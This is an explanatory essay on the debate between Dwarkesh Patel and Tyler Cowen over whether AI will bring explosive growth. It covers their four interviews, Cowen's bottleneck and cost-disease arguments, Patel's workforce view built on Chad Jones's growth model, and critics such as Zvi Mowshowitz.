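# Dwarkesh Patel and Tyler Cowen on whether AI will bring explosive economic growth

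## The four conversations and the question they debate

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Tyler Cowen disagree about how much artificial intelligence will speed up economic growth. Patel thinks that AI able to do human work would amount to a new and fast-growing workforce, and that the economy could then grow many times faster. Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, because people, rules, energy supplies and slow-moving sectors will hold it back. They debated this in two interviews that Patel published in January 2024 and January 2025. Cowen had already expressed parts of his position in two earlier interviews, from 2020 and 2022.

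Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia and directs its Mercatus Center, a research institute. He has written for the blog *Marginal Revolution* every day since 2003 and hosts the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. Patel was a student at the University of Texas at Austin when he first interviewed Cowen, the fourth guest on his podcast, which was then called *The Lunar Society*. Later guests on the show, now the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, include the heads of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Cowen's fourth and most recent interview was in January 2025, according to the podcast's episode list, which runs to 30 October 2026.

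Economists and AI developers still disagree about how much AI will speed up growth. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that 4–5% annual growth is a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could bring something like 10–15%.

### Growth rates and doubling times

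Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. It can rise because the country produces more or because prices go up. Statisticians remove the effect of price changes by valuing the output of different years at the same prices, which gives real GDP. In this debate, growth means the yearly percentage change in real GDP.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in the size of an economy over time. An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

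| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 times | 28 times |
| 20% | under 4 | 6.2 times | about 590 times |

The first row is roughly the current US growth rate. The second is half a percentage point higher, which is the size of effect Cowen expects from AI. After 35 years, that difference would leave the economy nearly a fifth larger than it would otherwise have been, but in any single year it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. At the 20% growth in the last row, the economy would be about 27 times as large by the time someone born today turned eighteen.

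Cowen likes to compare such figures with the historical record. Following the economic historian Gregory Clark, he dates the first sustained growth to England in the 1620s, at about 1% a year, and he puts the typical rate during the Industrial Revolution at about 1.5%. Output doubles in about 70 years at the first rate and about 47 years at the second. In the latest interview, Patel asked why AI would not bring "explosive" growth, which he defined as 20% or more a year, over ten times the pace of the Industrial Revolution.

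### 2020 and 2022: the ideas before the argument

The first interview, *Tyler Cowen - The Great Reset*, came out on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* on 10 July 2020, in the first summer of the pandemic. Its title came from a prediction in Cowen's 2017 book *The Complacent Class* that the United States would one day meet a crisis it was no longer flexible enough to handle. Patel and Cowen did not discuss AI, but they did discuss growth, because Cowen had long argued that the country was in a "great stagnation", a slowdown in innovation and living standards that he thinks probably began in 1973. Patel asked whether the inventiveness of the big technology companies had changed his mind. Cowen said it had not at all, because the stagnation was in education, health care and services outside technology, which were still stagnating. He added government, though he acknowledged that its productivity is hard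 to measure, and made a partial exception for health care, where he expected biomedical research to bring large advances within five to ten years.

When Patel asked him the 20% question four years later, Cowen began with nearly the same list: government, health care, education and nonprofits, which by his rough count make up half of the American economy. If these sectors gained little productivity during the internet boom, there is some reason to doubt that they will adopt AI quickly. The precedent is only suggestive, because a search engine cannot do a teacher's or a clerk's job, and Patel is asking about machines that could.

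In 2020, Patel asked whether growth confined to Earth must hit a limit. Cowen replied that neither living space nor energy looked to him like a binding constraint, though human conflict might be. By 2024, energy was one of the main things he expected to slow AI down. Both remarks can be right, because the first was about centuries and the second was about how many years it takes to build nuclear power stations.

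The second interview took place in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT was released. Cowen promoted it on his blog in *My podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*. They discussed *Talent*, his book with the investor Daniel Gross on how to spot gifted people, and the other idea that returns in the AI debate came up there. In *Tyler Cowen - Talent, Collapse, & Pessimism of Sex*, Patel said the book had made him think intelligence matters more than he had assumed. The book describes the returns to intelligence as convex, meaning that each increase is worth more than the one before, especially for inventors. Cowen answered that this holds within a "multiplicative model", in which intelligence pays off only for people who are also good at many other things. He said that plenty of geniuses cannot get out of bed in the morning, and that an employer should write them off.

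Suppose two people are scored from 1 to 10 on intelligence, determination and judgement, and what each achieves is the product of the three scores. Someone who scores 9, 1 and 1 achieves 9, while someone who scores 8, 8 and 8 achieves 512. One more point of intelligence adds 1 to the first total and 64 to the second. If achievement works this way, a technology that supplies only intelligence does little wherever the other factors are low. In the later interviews, Cowen extends the idea from one person's traits to the institutions around that person, which is a bigger claim and needs its own evidence. Patel eventually answers that AI can supply the other traits too.

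In 2022, Patel and Cowen discussed AI mainly as a possible danger to humanity and mentioned its effect on growth only in passing. Cowen doubted that the people most worried about the danger could do much to limit it. He blamed the stagnation mainly on easy discoveries having been used up. He thought new general-purpose technologies, which many industries can build on, would replenish the supply, but slowly. He cited progress in AI, mRNA research and serious talk of nuclear fusion as reasons to think the outlook was not so grim.

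### January 2024: 10% growth and the Sears catalogue

By the third interview, recorded at the Mercatus Center and published on 31 January 2024, AI was a main topic. The interview was occasioned by Cowen's book *GOAT*, about who was the greatest economist of all time, and Patel used Adam Smith to raise the question of growth. Smith had seen an economy growing at perhaps half a percent a year and still worked out how much markets and the division of labour could achieve. Patel asked whether Smith wouldn't look at billions of AI agents and predict 10% growth. Cowen thought that Smith could not have imagined that rate, and that even 3% would have astonished him. He added that Smith also paid attention to human bottlenecks and legal constraints, and might have expected both to limit AI.

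Patel then asked whether Cowen himself thought the world could move to 10% growth for decades, given that it had already made one such jump with industrialisation. "That does not seem plausible to me," Cowen said. He then argued separately that growth figures stop meaning anything over decades of very fast growth. They work best when the economy stays broadly the same, so that everyone eats apples and each year there are 10% more apples at about the same price. When the basket of things people buy changes, there is no longer a fixed standard for measuring growth.

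Statisticians compare output in different years by valuing it at the same prices, but the measured growth can depend on which year's prices they choose. Suppose an economy makes 100 apples at $1 each and one computer at $100. Some decades later it makes 100 apples, still at $1 each, and 100 computers, now also at $1 each. At the old prices, output has grown from $200 to $10,100, or about 50 times. At the new prices, it has grown from $101 to $200, so it has not quite doubled. Both calculations are correct. Statistical offices reduce the problem by updating the prices every year and chaining the yearly results together. This works well as long as each year resembles the one before it, which might not be true in an economy growing at 20% a year.

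Cowen's own illustration was a choice between spending $50,000 from the 1905 Sears, Roebuck catalogue and spending it from a catalogue of today. Sears was the American retailer whose mail-order catalogue once sold almost everything a household could want. Going by the consumer price index, which tracks the cost of everyday purchases, 1905 should be the easy choice, because a white shirt cost next to nothing then and $50,000 was worth well over a million of today's dollars. But most of what the old catalogue sold is not what people now want. Some might still choose 1905, but Cowen's point is that people have to think about it, even though 1905 is clearly better by the official figures.

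Some comparisons across long periods seem sound enough to him, such as estimates that compare the Roman Empire with Western Europe around 1730, because most output in both was farm produce and wheat can be compared with wheat. He rejects precise claims that people today are a certain percentage richer than a Roman.

This is a good argument, but it supports Cowen's side less than its place in the conversation might suggest. It gives no reason to expect slow growth, and Cowen said he was not denying there would be a lot of growth. If AI filled the shops with things nobody can buy today, the official figure could miss much of the gain, and Patel might be right about the world even if measured growth matched Cowen's forecast. The argument also applies to that forecast, since half a percentage point a year refers to the same statistic. But it is weaker over shorter periods. Over five or ten years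 of fairly ordinary growth, the basket of goods changes slowly enough for real GDP to be a fair test, and a jump to 20% would show up whichever prices were used.

In January 2024, Patel remarked that the early 20th century already looked like a slow take-off, with only a couple of decades between the V-2 rocket and the Moon landing. Cowen agreed that AI would be like this. He said that the great stagnation was over and that the old rates of change would return, mostly for the good, with a lot of disruption along the way. He gave no figure for those rates, and he thought the change would feel rather ordinary to the people living through it, as it did in the 20th century.

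### January 2025: the Berkeley recording

The fourth interview, "The #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans", came out on 9 January 2025. Patel had recorded it the previous autumn before an audience in Berkeley, at the Progress Conference 2024, a gathering for people who study what makes technology and living standards advance. The presidential election had not yet happened, and Cowen speaks of Donald Trump as a candidate he does not want to win. The AI he has in mind is therefore GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model then only weeks old. When he calls the markets "startlingly normal" and takes that as a sign that investors do not expect super-rapid growth, he is describing the interest rates and share prices of autumn 2024.

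Patel and Cowen spent the first fifteen minutes on growth and AI. Cowen gave Patel the half percentage point figure for the first time, and Patel pressed him harder than in any other part of the conversation. Patel also reminded him that nine months earlier he had been more or less indifferent to AI. Cowen said he could not remember what he had thought in which month, but he saw more potential in AI than a year before, and it had "made progress more quickly than I had been expecting". He had written a set of economics questions to test GPT-4 but had since dropped them as too easy. He said it would not shock him if a model regularly beat human experts at such questions within three years. He compared himself to Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who won his first match against IBM's computer Deep Blue and lost the second.

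Cowen's reasons for expecting modest growth had also shifted. In January 2024 some of his doubts were about intelligence. He suggested that parts of the universe might not be "legible", in which case a smarter machine would get no further than a less smart one, and he was unsure what the returns to better AI would be. In Berkeley he told Patel that he strongly believed the AIs would be smart and conscientious, but he argued that growth would be limited by everything they would have to work with and through, starting with the people in the room. That makes his position harder to test by watching the models improve, because he already expects them to.

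Cowen also described the visibility of AI's effects differently in the two 2024 conversations. In January he said that AI would visibly raise productivity growth. By the autumn he said that people would hardly notice the change in any given year, although it would transform the world over 30 or 40 years. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because an economist with a long run of data could see an effect that nobody feels from one year to the next. But a few unremarkable years would fit both his forecast and one in which AI adds nothing.

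## Cowen's case that AI will add about half a percentage point a year

Cowen's case starts from the slow half of the US economy that he described to Patel in Berkeley. He guessed that government consumption is 18% of the economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%. Nonprofits make up the rest of that half, though he had no figure for them. He doubted that these sectors would use AI well and thought it would take some 30 years for anything better to replace them. Less regulated sectors may change very quickly, but in his view that gives only "a modest boost in growth rates".

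Cowen's sum is a little too high because it counts some activity twice. Public schools belong to both government and education, and many American hospitals belong to both health care and the nonprofit sector. By 2026 he put the sluggish share at 40% to 50%.

### Cost disease and the barbershop

Cowen expects the slow sectors to hold back growth more over time because of cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s using the performing arts. A string quartet needs four players and about half an hour to perform a piece, just as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers now produce far more per hour and earn more, so musicians' pay has to rise too, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying tickets anyway, concerts take up a larger share of spending even though the quartet is no more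 productive.

With AI, software is the equivalent of the factory. As software gets cheaper, its share of spending can shrink, and total growth then depends more on hospitals and schools. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a nine-point summary of his position, Cowen (2025) predicts that this shift will happen faster the more efficient AI becomes.

Patel objected that cost disease occurs only because workers are scarce. A barber's pay rises when other industries compete for the same people. If AI can do human work, every barbershop and restaurant could have a thousand times the workers. Cowen answered that cost disease is one case of a more general principle. Suppose production needs five inputs and one, intelligence, becomes abundant. The other four then limit output more tightly, so they become more valuable and each further unit of intelligence becomes less valuable.

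Patel was right about the original mechanism, and Cowen's answer replaces it with diminishing returns. A barbershop with a thousand workers still has only a few chairs and a few hundred customers. But we can infer little about how fast the economy will grow from diminishing returns in general until someone specifies which inputs stay scarce and why AI cannot help make more of them. AI can design chairs and perhaps one day build them, so Cowen needs limits that are harder to remove than a shortage of chairs.

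### Regulation, energy and resistance

In one example, he told Patel that a drug that would once have taken 20 years to develop might take 10, but would still have to go through clinical trials and regulation. Suppose a drug needs 12 years of research and 8 years of trials. An AI that did the research instantly would cut the total to 8 years, and no further improvement in its research could shorten that. In the 2025 post, Cowen argues that if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number that reach patients will depend on how fast the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, approves them.

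Patel thought that AI would help here as well, since it could write the best report the FDA had ever seen. Cowen has since suggested on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that AI might instead hinder regulators by swamping them with well-written but pointless public comments, and he thought this had already begun. In Sana's 2026 interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he also told Joel Hellermark, the AI company's founder, that simulation would not be enough to test most new biological ideas and that "literally millions of humans" would have to run experiments.

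Cowen also saw energy as a limit. He found the signs for nuclear power in the United States encouraging but thought new plants could take ten years or more, and would then supply only "a smidgen" of what Patel's vision required. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the interview, accepted that energy could be a bottleneck but noted that a shortage would itself imply quite a lot of growth. AI would run short of power only if firms found it worth running on an enormous scale.

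When Patel asked him to name the specific bottlenecks, Cowen pointed to the audience and said, "Humans. Here they are." He expected opposition to grow once AI visibly changed the world, mostly from people who did not fear doom but had raised their children for a different kind of life. He called this "a massive fight" and said he had no prediction of how it would go.

In 2026 Cowen said more about who would resist AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports a talk in New York in which Cowen named Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners as the people most likely to lose out. On EconTalk he imagined a consulting partner who earns $1.4 million a year having to move to Houston and work for an energy company for $300,000. People like that have political influence, so their resentment could lead to new laws. This mechanism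 is plausible, but nobody can quantify it, and Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point has to allow for it somehow.

### What extra intelligence is worth

Cowen told anyone who doubted that bottlenecks matter to visit a mid-tier state university and sit with the committee planning how to use AI in the curriculum. He predicted that the committee's report would sound like GPT-4. His more serious example was clean water. Most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks a reliable supply, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce. He thinks rich countries are in a similar position more often than they realise, and will be again when they try to use strong AI. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that knowledge is enough, but a weaker one to Patel, who is imagining something closer to a supply of engineers than a supply of engineering manuals.

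Cowen also argued from wages. If intelligence were as productive as people in technology believe, employers should pay a great deal for it, but he called the returns to IQ in the labour market "amazingly low". His explanation, much as in 2022, was that success takes a combination of traits: "It's the bundle, and the bundles are scarce." Patel replied that AI would also be conscientious and would work around the clock, and Cowen accepted this.

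Cowen's wage evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. It measures how much more one person earns than another for being cleverer, when both are human and need sleep. An inventor's wage also leaves out most of what other people gain from the invention. And the evidence covers only the human range of intelligence, while Patel is asking about a large increase in the number of capable minds and perhaps about minds outside that range.

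Cowen anticipates part of this objection in the 2025 post and answers with the O-ring model, in which one weak part can ruin a whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Suppose a project has four steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Machines do three of the steps with 80% reliability each, and a person does the fourth with 50%. The project then succeeds about 26% of the time, and even perfect machines would raise that only to 50%. Cowen expects humans to become the weakest part of most such projects soon. He tells his readers that they are not smart enough to notice directly how much better OpenAI's "o5" would be than its o3.

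In this example AI nearly doubles the success rate before it hits the limit, and the limit disappears if a machine takes over the fourth step. Hellermark suggested this could happen in call centres, where AI agents might soon need no human help. Cowen expected call centres to be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but he said they were a tiny part of most economies. He thought some sectors would run on AI alone, though "not most of the economy for the next 20 or 30 years". The Stanford economist Chad Jones, whose growth models Cowen distrusts, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) finds that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

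Cowen called people in the Bay Area the smartest and most ambitious he had ever met, but he thinks they miss all this because their models of the world make intelligence matter much more than it does. His multiplicative model suggests why they might make this mistake. In a place where almost everyone is driven and well connected, and money is easy to raise, a little more intelligence makes a large difference. Someone who has spent a career there could easily expect the same in a hospital or a town hall.

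Cowen also still thinks, as he did in January 2024, that intelligence may not solve some problems at all. His example in *My new podcast with Dwarkesh Patel* (2024) was a theory uniting quantum mechanics with general relativity, which he was not sure anyone could get by choosing to "turn up the dial on smarts". He also suggested there that fitting AI into people's work might matter more than building better models. He used the physics example again with Hellermark in 2026, adding that experimental data might be what is lacking. He expected AI to solve many of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, if they have solutions, but he was not sure that this would raise living standards much until someone turned the results into things people can use.

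### Electricity and the 2% trend

Cowen judges how fast AI will spread by looking at earlier technologies. He told Patel that it would be "a tough slog, like the printing press, like electricity", and that people who study how technologies spread never expect a rapid take-off. In the 2025 post he writes that electricity arguably took up to forty years. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout of shafts and belts. Most of the gain came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Cowen expects AI to be quicker than electricity, but he thinks companies will have to reorganise in much the same way.

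Hellermark pointed out that AI had already spread much faster, from nobody to more than half of office workers in two or three years, and asked why growth did not reflect it. Cowen replied that growth figures are bad at measuring radical technologies. Earlier in the interview he had given another reason, that people at work use AI mostly for what he calls freelancing. Someone who needed four hours to write a memo now needs ten minutes and takes the rest as leisure. Reorganising a company is much harder. He imagined telling a 40-year-old employee that nobody would fire them but that their whole job would change the next day. He expects that in many sectors new companies will have to displace the old ones, which can take a generation. The distinction between using a tool and reorganising around it is probably the best part of his case, because it explains how hundreds of millions of people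 can use AI while productivity figures hardly move.

Cowen also argues from the steadiness of American growth. He says it has rarely been far from 2% a year, through all the changes in how people live, and admits that he cannot explain why. He advises distrusting any forecast very far from 2% unless the forecaster can explain this steadiness. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares average US income per person since 1870 with a line rising by 2% a year, and the two stay close over the long run. Cowen mentions the year 1600, but the pattern cannot go back nearly that far for income per person, because four centuries of 2% growth would mean that the average person in 1600 lived on about $20 a year in today's money.

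Since 1870 the country has adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers, and its growth rate has not moved away from 2% for long. Big inventions may keep growth at 2%, in which case AI could be the next one and the rate might not change at all. This record counts heavily against a forecast of 20%, but it also counts against Cowen's, because a rise to 2.5% that lasted for decades would break a 150-year pattern.

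Patel countered that a farmer in 2000 BC had an even longer record of steadiness to rely on and would have been wrong to think it could never end. Cowen replied that he would have told the farmer that change was going to take a long time, and that they would have shaken hands on it.

### The guess and its restatements

Cowen does not derive the half-point figure from any of these arguments, and in the 2025 post he calls it "very much a guess". He also rejects using standard growth models to find a better estimate, because he does not think AI is simply more labour, more capital or higher productivity. He compares AI to Star Trek technology falling into the backyard, because people then have to work out how to combine it with everything else they do.

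Cowen came closest to giving a source for the figure in his conversation with Hellermark. He said that between 1995 and 1998 American companies adopted better software and inventory management, and productivity growth rose by roughly 0.5 percentage points, which he takes as proof that a boost of this size can happen. He agreed that AI is much better than 1990s software but said this does not matter, because the speed of adoption sets the limit.

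If ordinary business software could add half a percentage point despite the same slow institutions, half a point looks more like a minimum for AI than a best guess. But Cowen's software example covers only three years, and he expects AI to sustain the same boost for 30 or 40.

He kept to the figure throughout the first half of 2026. In January he gave half a point as his central forecast on the technology talk show TBPN and said a full point was possible, according to a published summary of the interview. At the New York talk in May he again forecast a rise from 2% to 2.5%, and he told Hellermark the same. But he became more optimistic about what the extra growth would do for the US government's debt. According to the January summary, he thought half a point would leave the debt precarious, and he expected about six years of roughly 7% inflation to shrink it. In May, Lichtenberg reports,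 he said growth of 2.5% would bring the debt to "a manageable level".

### Half a point and a transformed world

In Berkeley Cowen said that over 30 or 40 years half a point a year makes "an enormous difference" and "will transform the entire world". The first claim can be checked. If growth is 2.5% instead of 2% for 35 years, the economy ends up larger by a factor of

(1.025 / 1.02)^35 ≈ 1.19

so people are about 19% richer than they would otherwise have been. Cowen gives the credit to compounding, but compounding hardly comes into it. Adding half a point 35 times gives 17.5%, and compounding supplies only the last point or so. Ordinary 2% growth would double incomes over the same period without any help from AI.

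The gain can also be measured in time. At 2% growth, an economy takes between eight and nine years to become 19% larger. After 40 years of the extra half point, the lead is almost exactly ten years. This matches Cowen's example of the drug that arrives in 10 years instead of 20. In both cases people get improvements about a decade early. That is a large benefit, especially for anyone who is ill, but few people would call the world of ten years from now transformed.

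Cowen's best answer, as in the argument about the Sears catalogue, is that GDP does not capture the benefits he has in mind. He told Hellermark that a cure for pancreatic cancer would barely raise the growth rate. Before the cure exists, no amount of money can buy it, so its price falls "from infinity to some finite sum", and there is no sensible way to turn that into a percentage. He expects that over about 40 years medicine will cure basically everything that kills people. GDP also leaves out the leisure that office workers gain from AI. He compares the coming decades to the period from 1895 to 1925, when each year felt fairly normal but by the end people could see that the world had changed.

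The 19% also depends on the assumption that growth without AI would have stayed at 2%, which Cowen may not believe. According to the organisers' description of his New York talk, which appears in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he called AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. If there would be a crisis without AI, AI is worth more than the calculation suggests.

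The two claims can both be true only if the half point refers to measured growth and the transformation refers to people's lives. The half point therefore cannot be treated as Cowen's estimate of how important AI will be, and anyone who concludes from it that AI will not matter much has misunderstood him.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz thinks the number is wrong even as a forecast of GDP. He accuses Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, by analogy with the lump of labour fallacy. That is the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so every newcomer takes somebody else's job. In his view, Cowen reasons as if the world had a fixed number of uses for intelligence and any extra would go to waste. When something useful becomes cheap, people usually find new uses for it.

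This does not quite fairly describe what Cowen told Patel. He said that the value of extra intelligence falls as it becomes abundant, which is true of nearly everything and does not require demand to be fixed. But the argument depends on how fast it falls, and Cowen gives no estimate. In the 2025 post he goes further, writing that when the most advanced models work with humans, "those extra smarts largely will be wasted", which is much closer to the view Mowshowitz was attacking.

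The other objection is that half a point makes sense only if AI progress stalls. Mowshowitz could make sense of the interview only by assuming that AI never gets far beyond its current form. He also thought that Cowen's own expectations about AI, taken one at a time, implied more growth than Cowen's half a point.

Cowen has never accepted that he is assuming a stall. In *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), he recommended Mowshowitz's review of the previous interview to his readers as "very long, very detailed, and very good", but did not reply to its criticisms. He comes closer to an answer in the last point of the February 2025 post, where he writes, without mentioning Mowshowitz, that none of his views rest on pessimism about what AI models will be able to do. In a column for *The Free Press* in the summer of 2026, Cowen recalled that when a friend asked what could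 stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he replied, "Not much."

Cowen therefore does not expect a stall, but this makes his position harder to defend, because he has to explain why very capable AI would add very little growth. Few forecasts combine the two. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the US economy up to 2030. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth. In the "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15%. Moll and Imas are closer to Cowen in outlook. They are "extremely bullish" about AI's capabilities and expect long delays before its economic effects arrive, yet their baseline of 4–5% growth implies a boost four to six times the size of his.

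Their figure drops to Cowen's only if the slow half of the economy is very slow. Cowen accepts that his forecast depends on this. When Hellermark asked what would make him raise it to two points or more, he said he would do so immediately if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to adopt AI. He knew of no logical barrier to that, but thought it "highly, highly unlikely".

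## Patel's case that AI is a new and growing workforce

Patel treats AI as an increase in population. An AI that could do everything a person does would be, in economic terms, another worker, and companies could run as many copies of it as they had chips for. Some copies would do ordinary jobs, while others would do research, which raises what everyone can produce, or help build more AI. In Berkeley, Patel asked Cowen to forget about AI and imagine that the world's labour force doubled overnight. He suspected that people who hear "AI" think of GPT-4, when he means something as smart as a human.

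### Growth from more researchers

Patel borrowed his growth model from Chad Jones, who had spoken at the conference the day before. In this model, lasting growth in income per person comes from new ideas, which researchers produce. Any number of people can use the same idea at once. For example, each barber needs a separate pair of scissors, but every scissors factory can use the same better way of making them.

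The model also assumes that ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If *A* is the stock of ideas and *S* the number of researchers, then

growth rate of *A* = θ *S*^λ / *A*^β

where θ is a constant for how productive research is. λ measures how much extra researchers add. When it is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast, and when it is lower they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at λ*n* and the bottom at β times the growth rate of ideas, so the growth rate of ideas settles at λ*n*/β.

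Jones and three co-authors estimated a β of about 3 for the American economy, taking λ as 1. With those values, the research workforce must grow 60% a year to produce growth of 20%. (These are continuous rates. If 20% is the increase from one year to the next, the workforce must grow 73% a year, because 1.2³ is about 1.73.) If the workforce grows 4.5% a year, growth is only 1.5%.

Patel told Cowen that doubling the population or increasing it tenfold would produce explosive growth in this model. That growth would be temporary. Suppose ideas are growing at 1.5% a year and the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold. Growth jumps to 15%, falls to about 5% within five years and eventually returns to 1.5%. The world ends up with about 2.2 times the ideas it would otherwise have had. For growth to stay at 20%, the AI workforce has to keep multiplying.

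The workforce can grow more slowly if AI does ordinary work as well as research. Total output then grows at *n* + λ*n*/β, where *n* is the workforce's growth rate, provided that buildings, machines and energy keep up. A workforce growing 15% a year would be enough for 20% growth, with 15 points coming from extra workers and 5 from better ideas.

The research workforce in this calculation is smaller than the number of AI agents that the world's chips could run. Many of those agents would do ordinary jobs, and an agent that can write code but cannot plan an experiment can do only part of a researcher's job, however many copies a company runs. Copies of one model are also likely to try the same things, which would lower λ.

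Even AI agents that could do the whole job would take time to matter. Suppose a field has 99 human researchers and AI that does the work of one more, and the amount of AI work grows fivefold every year. The total workforce grows by 4% in the first year, 19% in the second and 81% in the third. A few years without dramatic change would therefore not prove Patel wrong. But this calculation holds only if AI can fully replace the human researchers, and he and Cowen disagree mostly about whether it can.

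### Who agrees with Chad Jones?

Cowen cited Jones as an expert who was not predicting super-rapid growth, and asked who he himself was to say anything different. Patel passes over that forecast but accepts Jones's model. When he brought up the model, Cowen said he did not agree with it and called it "far too much a one-factor model".

Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. But because machines have yet to take over the weak links, he expects only a modest addition to growth in the medium term, as Conversable Economist reports. This supports Cowen less than he suggests, since he rejects much of the reasoning that makes Jones an authority. Patel can answer that AI able to do every task would leave no weak links, but his forecast then depends on when such AI arrives.

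Economists who take AI seriously also have doubts about the model. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, says in an interview on the group's site that people have anchored too much on it. He thinks a "Schumpeterian" model may be closer to the truth in some contexts. In such models, firms innovate to take markets from one another, so growth also depends on what they stand to gain.

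### Geniuses, copies and a doubled population

Cowen thought that innovation depends on the quality of the best people and institutions. Patel tested this with a blog post about the scarcity of very intelligent workers by Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author at *Marginal Revolution*. If one American worker in a thousand is a genius, a labour force of 164 million has 164,000 of them, and those who work on one problem are unavailable for others. Patel asked about having a thousand times more, as many geniuses as the country now has workers. He also asked whether an organisation with a thousand more people like its best colleague would really not grow any faster.

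Cowen said he had disagreed with the post and pointed to the low returns to IQ in wages. That may answer Tabarrok, but it doesn't answer the question about colleagues, because a person's best colleague already has all the traits that Cowen considers scarce. Jones's model is more useful here. With β at 3, a thousandfold increase in researchers eventually raises the stock of ideas tenfold, or about threefold if λ is only one half. Diminishing returns cancel out most of the increase, even in the model Patel likes, but the remaining gain is far larger than the 19% that an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would add over 35 years.

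In January 2024, Patel asked whether billions of AI copies could play the role of population in the standard account of economic growth. Cowen replied that at some point the number of copies would stop mattering, and the important things would be "how good the best thing we have is" and how well it fitted into other systems with their own bottlenecks. Patel thought this pointed to larger gains, and gave the example of Jewish scientists, who have won about a fifth of Nobel Prizes although Jews are a very small share of the population. Cowen suggested a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann as an analogy, and thought the result would be excellent but "not a science fiction novel".

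A copy of a program is as good as the original, so once the best AI matches the best person, a company can have both quality and quantity. A hundred is therefore an oddly small number to choose. This doesn't affect Cowen's point about fitting AI into other systems, which is the stronger part of his reply.

Patel also offered a crude rule in that conversation, that the AI population only has to grow faster than research productivity falls each year. This is enough to speed growth up, but not to keep it at 20%, because faster growth uses up ideas faster. With β at 3, research productivity falls three times as fast as ideas grow, which is 4.5% a year when growth is 1.5% and 60% a year when growth is 20%.

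Cowen had become less convinced that research productivity was falling, because researchers' wages had risen. Patel said that a Google engineer today might achieve less than one in the company's early days and still earn more, because a tiny change to a page now reaches billions of users. Cowen conceded that this might be true of Google, but said that drug companies profit only from medicines that work. Patel's argument is stronger, because a larger and richer world also pays more for each medicine that works, so wages can rise while each researcher discovers less.

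Cowen's other evidence was that scientists from China, India and South Korea had joined the world economy without raising productivity growth. This is a problem for a theory in which more researchers always mean faster growth, but not for Jones's model, in which new researchers may only make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

When Patel asked about doubling the labour force, Cowen was not sure that it would noticeably change the growth rate. In Jones's model, it would do so for a time. If the number of researchers also doubled, the growth rate of ideas would double at once, then lose half of that increase in about nine years. The stock of ideas would end up permanently 26% higher than it would otherwise have been. On the other side, Cowen mentioned Renaissance Florence, where about 60,000 people in the city and surrounding countryside produced an extraordinary amount of great art because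 so much went right at the top. Florence shows that numbers are not enough, but it is weaker evidence on whether they help, because it is famous for producing what other towns of its size did not.

Patel then asked whether a world with a tenth as many people could have today's economy and technology. Cowen said no, but argued that growth and decline are not symmetrical. A company that shrinks too much can collapse, he said, but tripling its staff does not triple its results. This is a reasonable point about companies, but Patel's smaller world could have always been small. If so, Cowen's answer implies that a larger population helped to build the present economy.

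### The farmer and China

After giving his example of the farmer in 2000 BC, Patel asked whether Cowen would at least agree that growth could accelerate without bottlenecks cancelling the gain. Cowen said he did not know what "could" meant, and turned to market prices and expert opinion. The example supports Patel on that point but does not help predict when growth will accelerate, because the farmer's descendants waited more than 3,600 years, until the England of the 1620s.

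Patel pointed to China as a more recent case. It grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took power, and he asked where the bottlenecks were then. Cowen first talked about China's present troubles, such as an income per person not much above Mexico's. When Patel pressed him, Cowen said China had started from an income of about $200 per person.

The objection that China had catch-up growth does answer Patel's point, because China was adopting machines and methods that richer countries already used. Patel replied, roughly, that people in the future may think us as poor as the Chinese were then. They may, but we can't copy technology from the future, so AI would have to invent it first. The example still supports Patel in part, because it shows that a society can build factories, train workers and rearrange its cities fast enough to grow 10% a year for 30 years, or about 17-fold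 in total.

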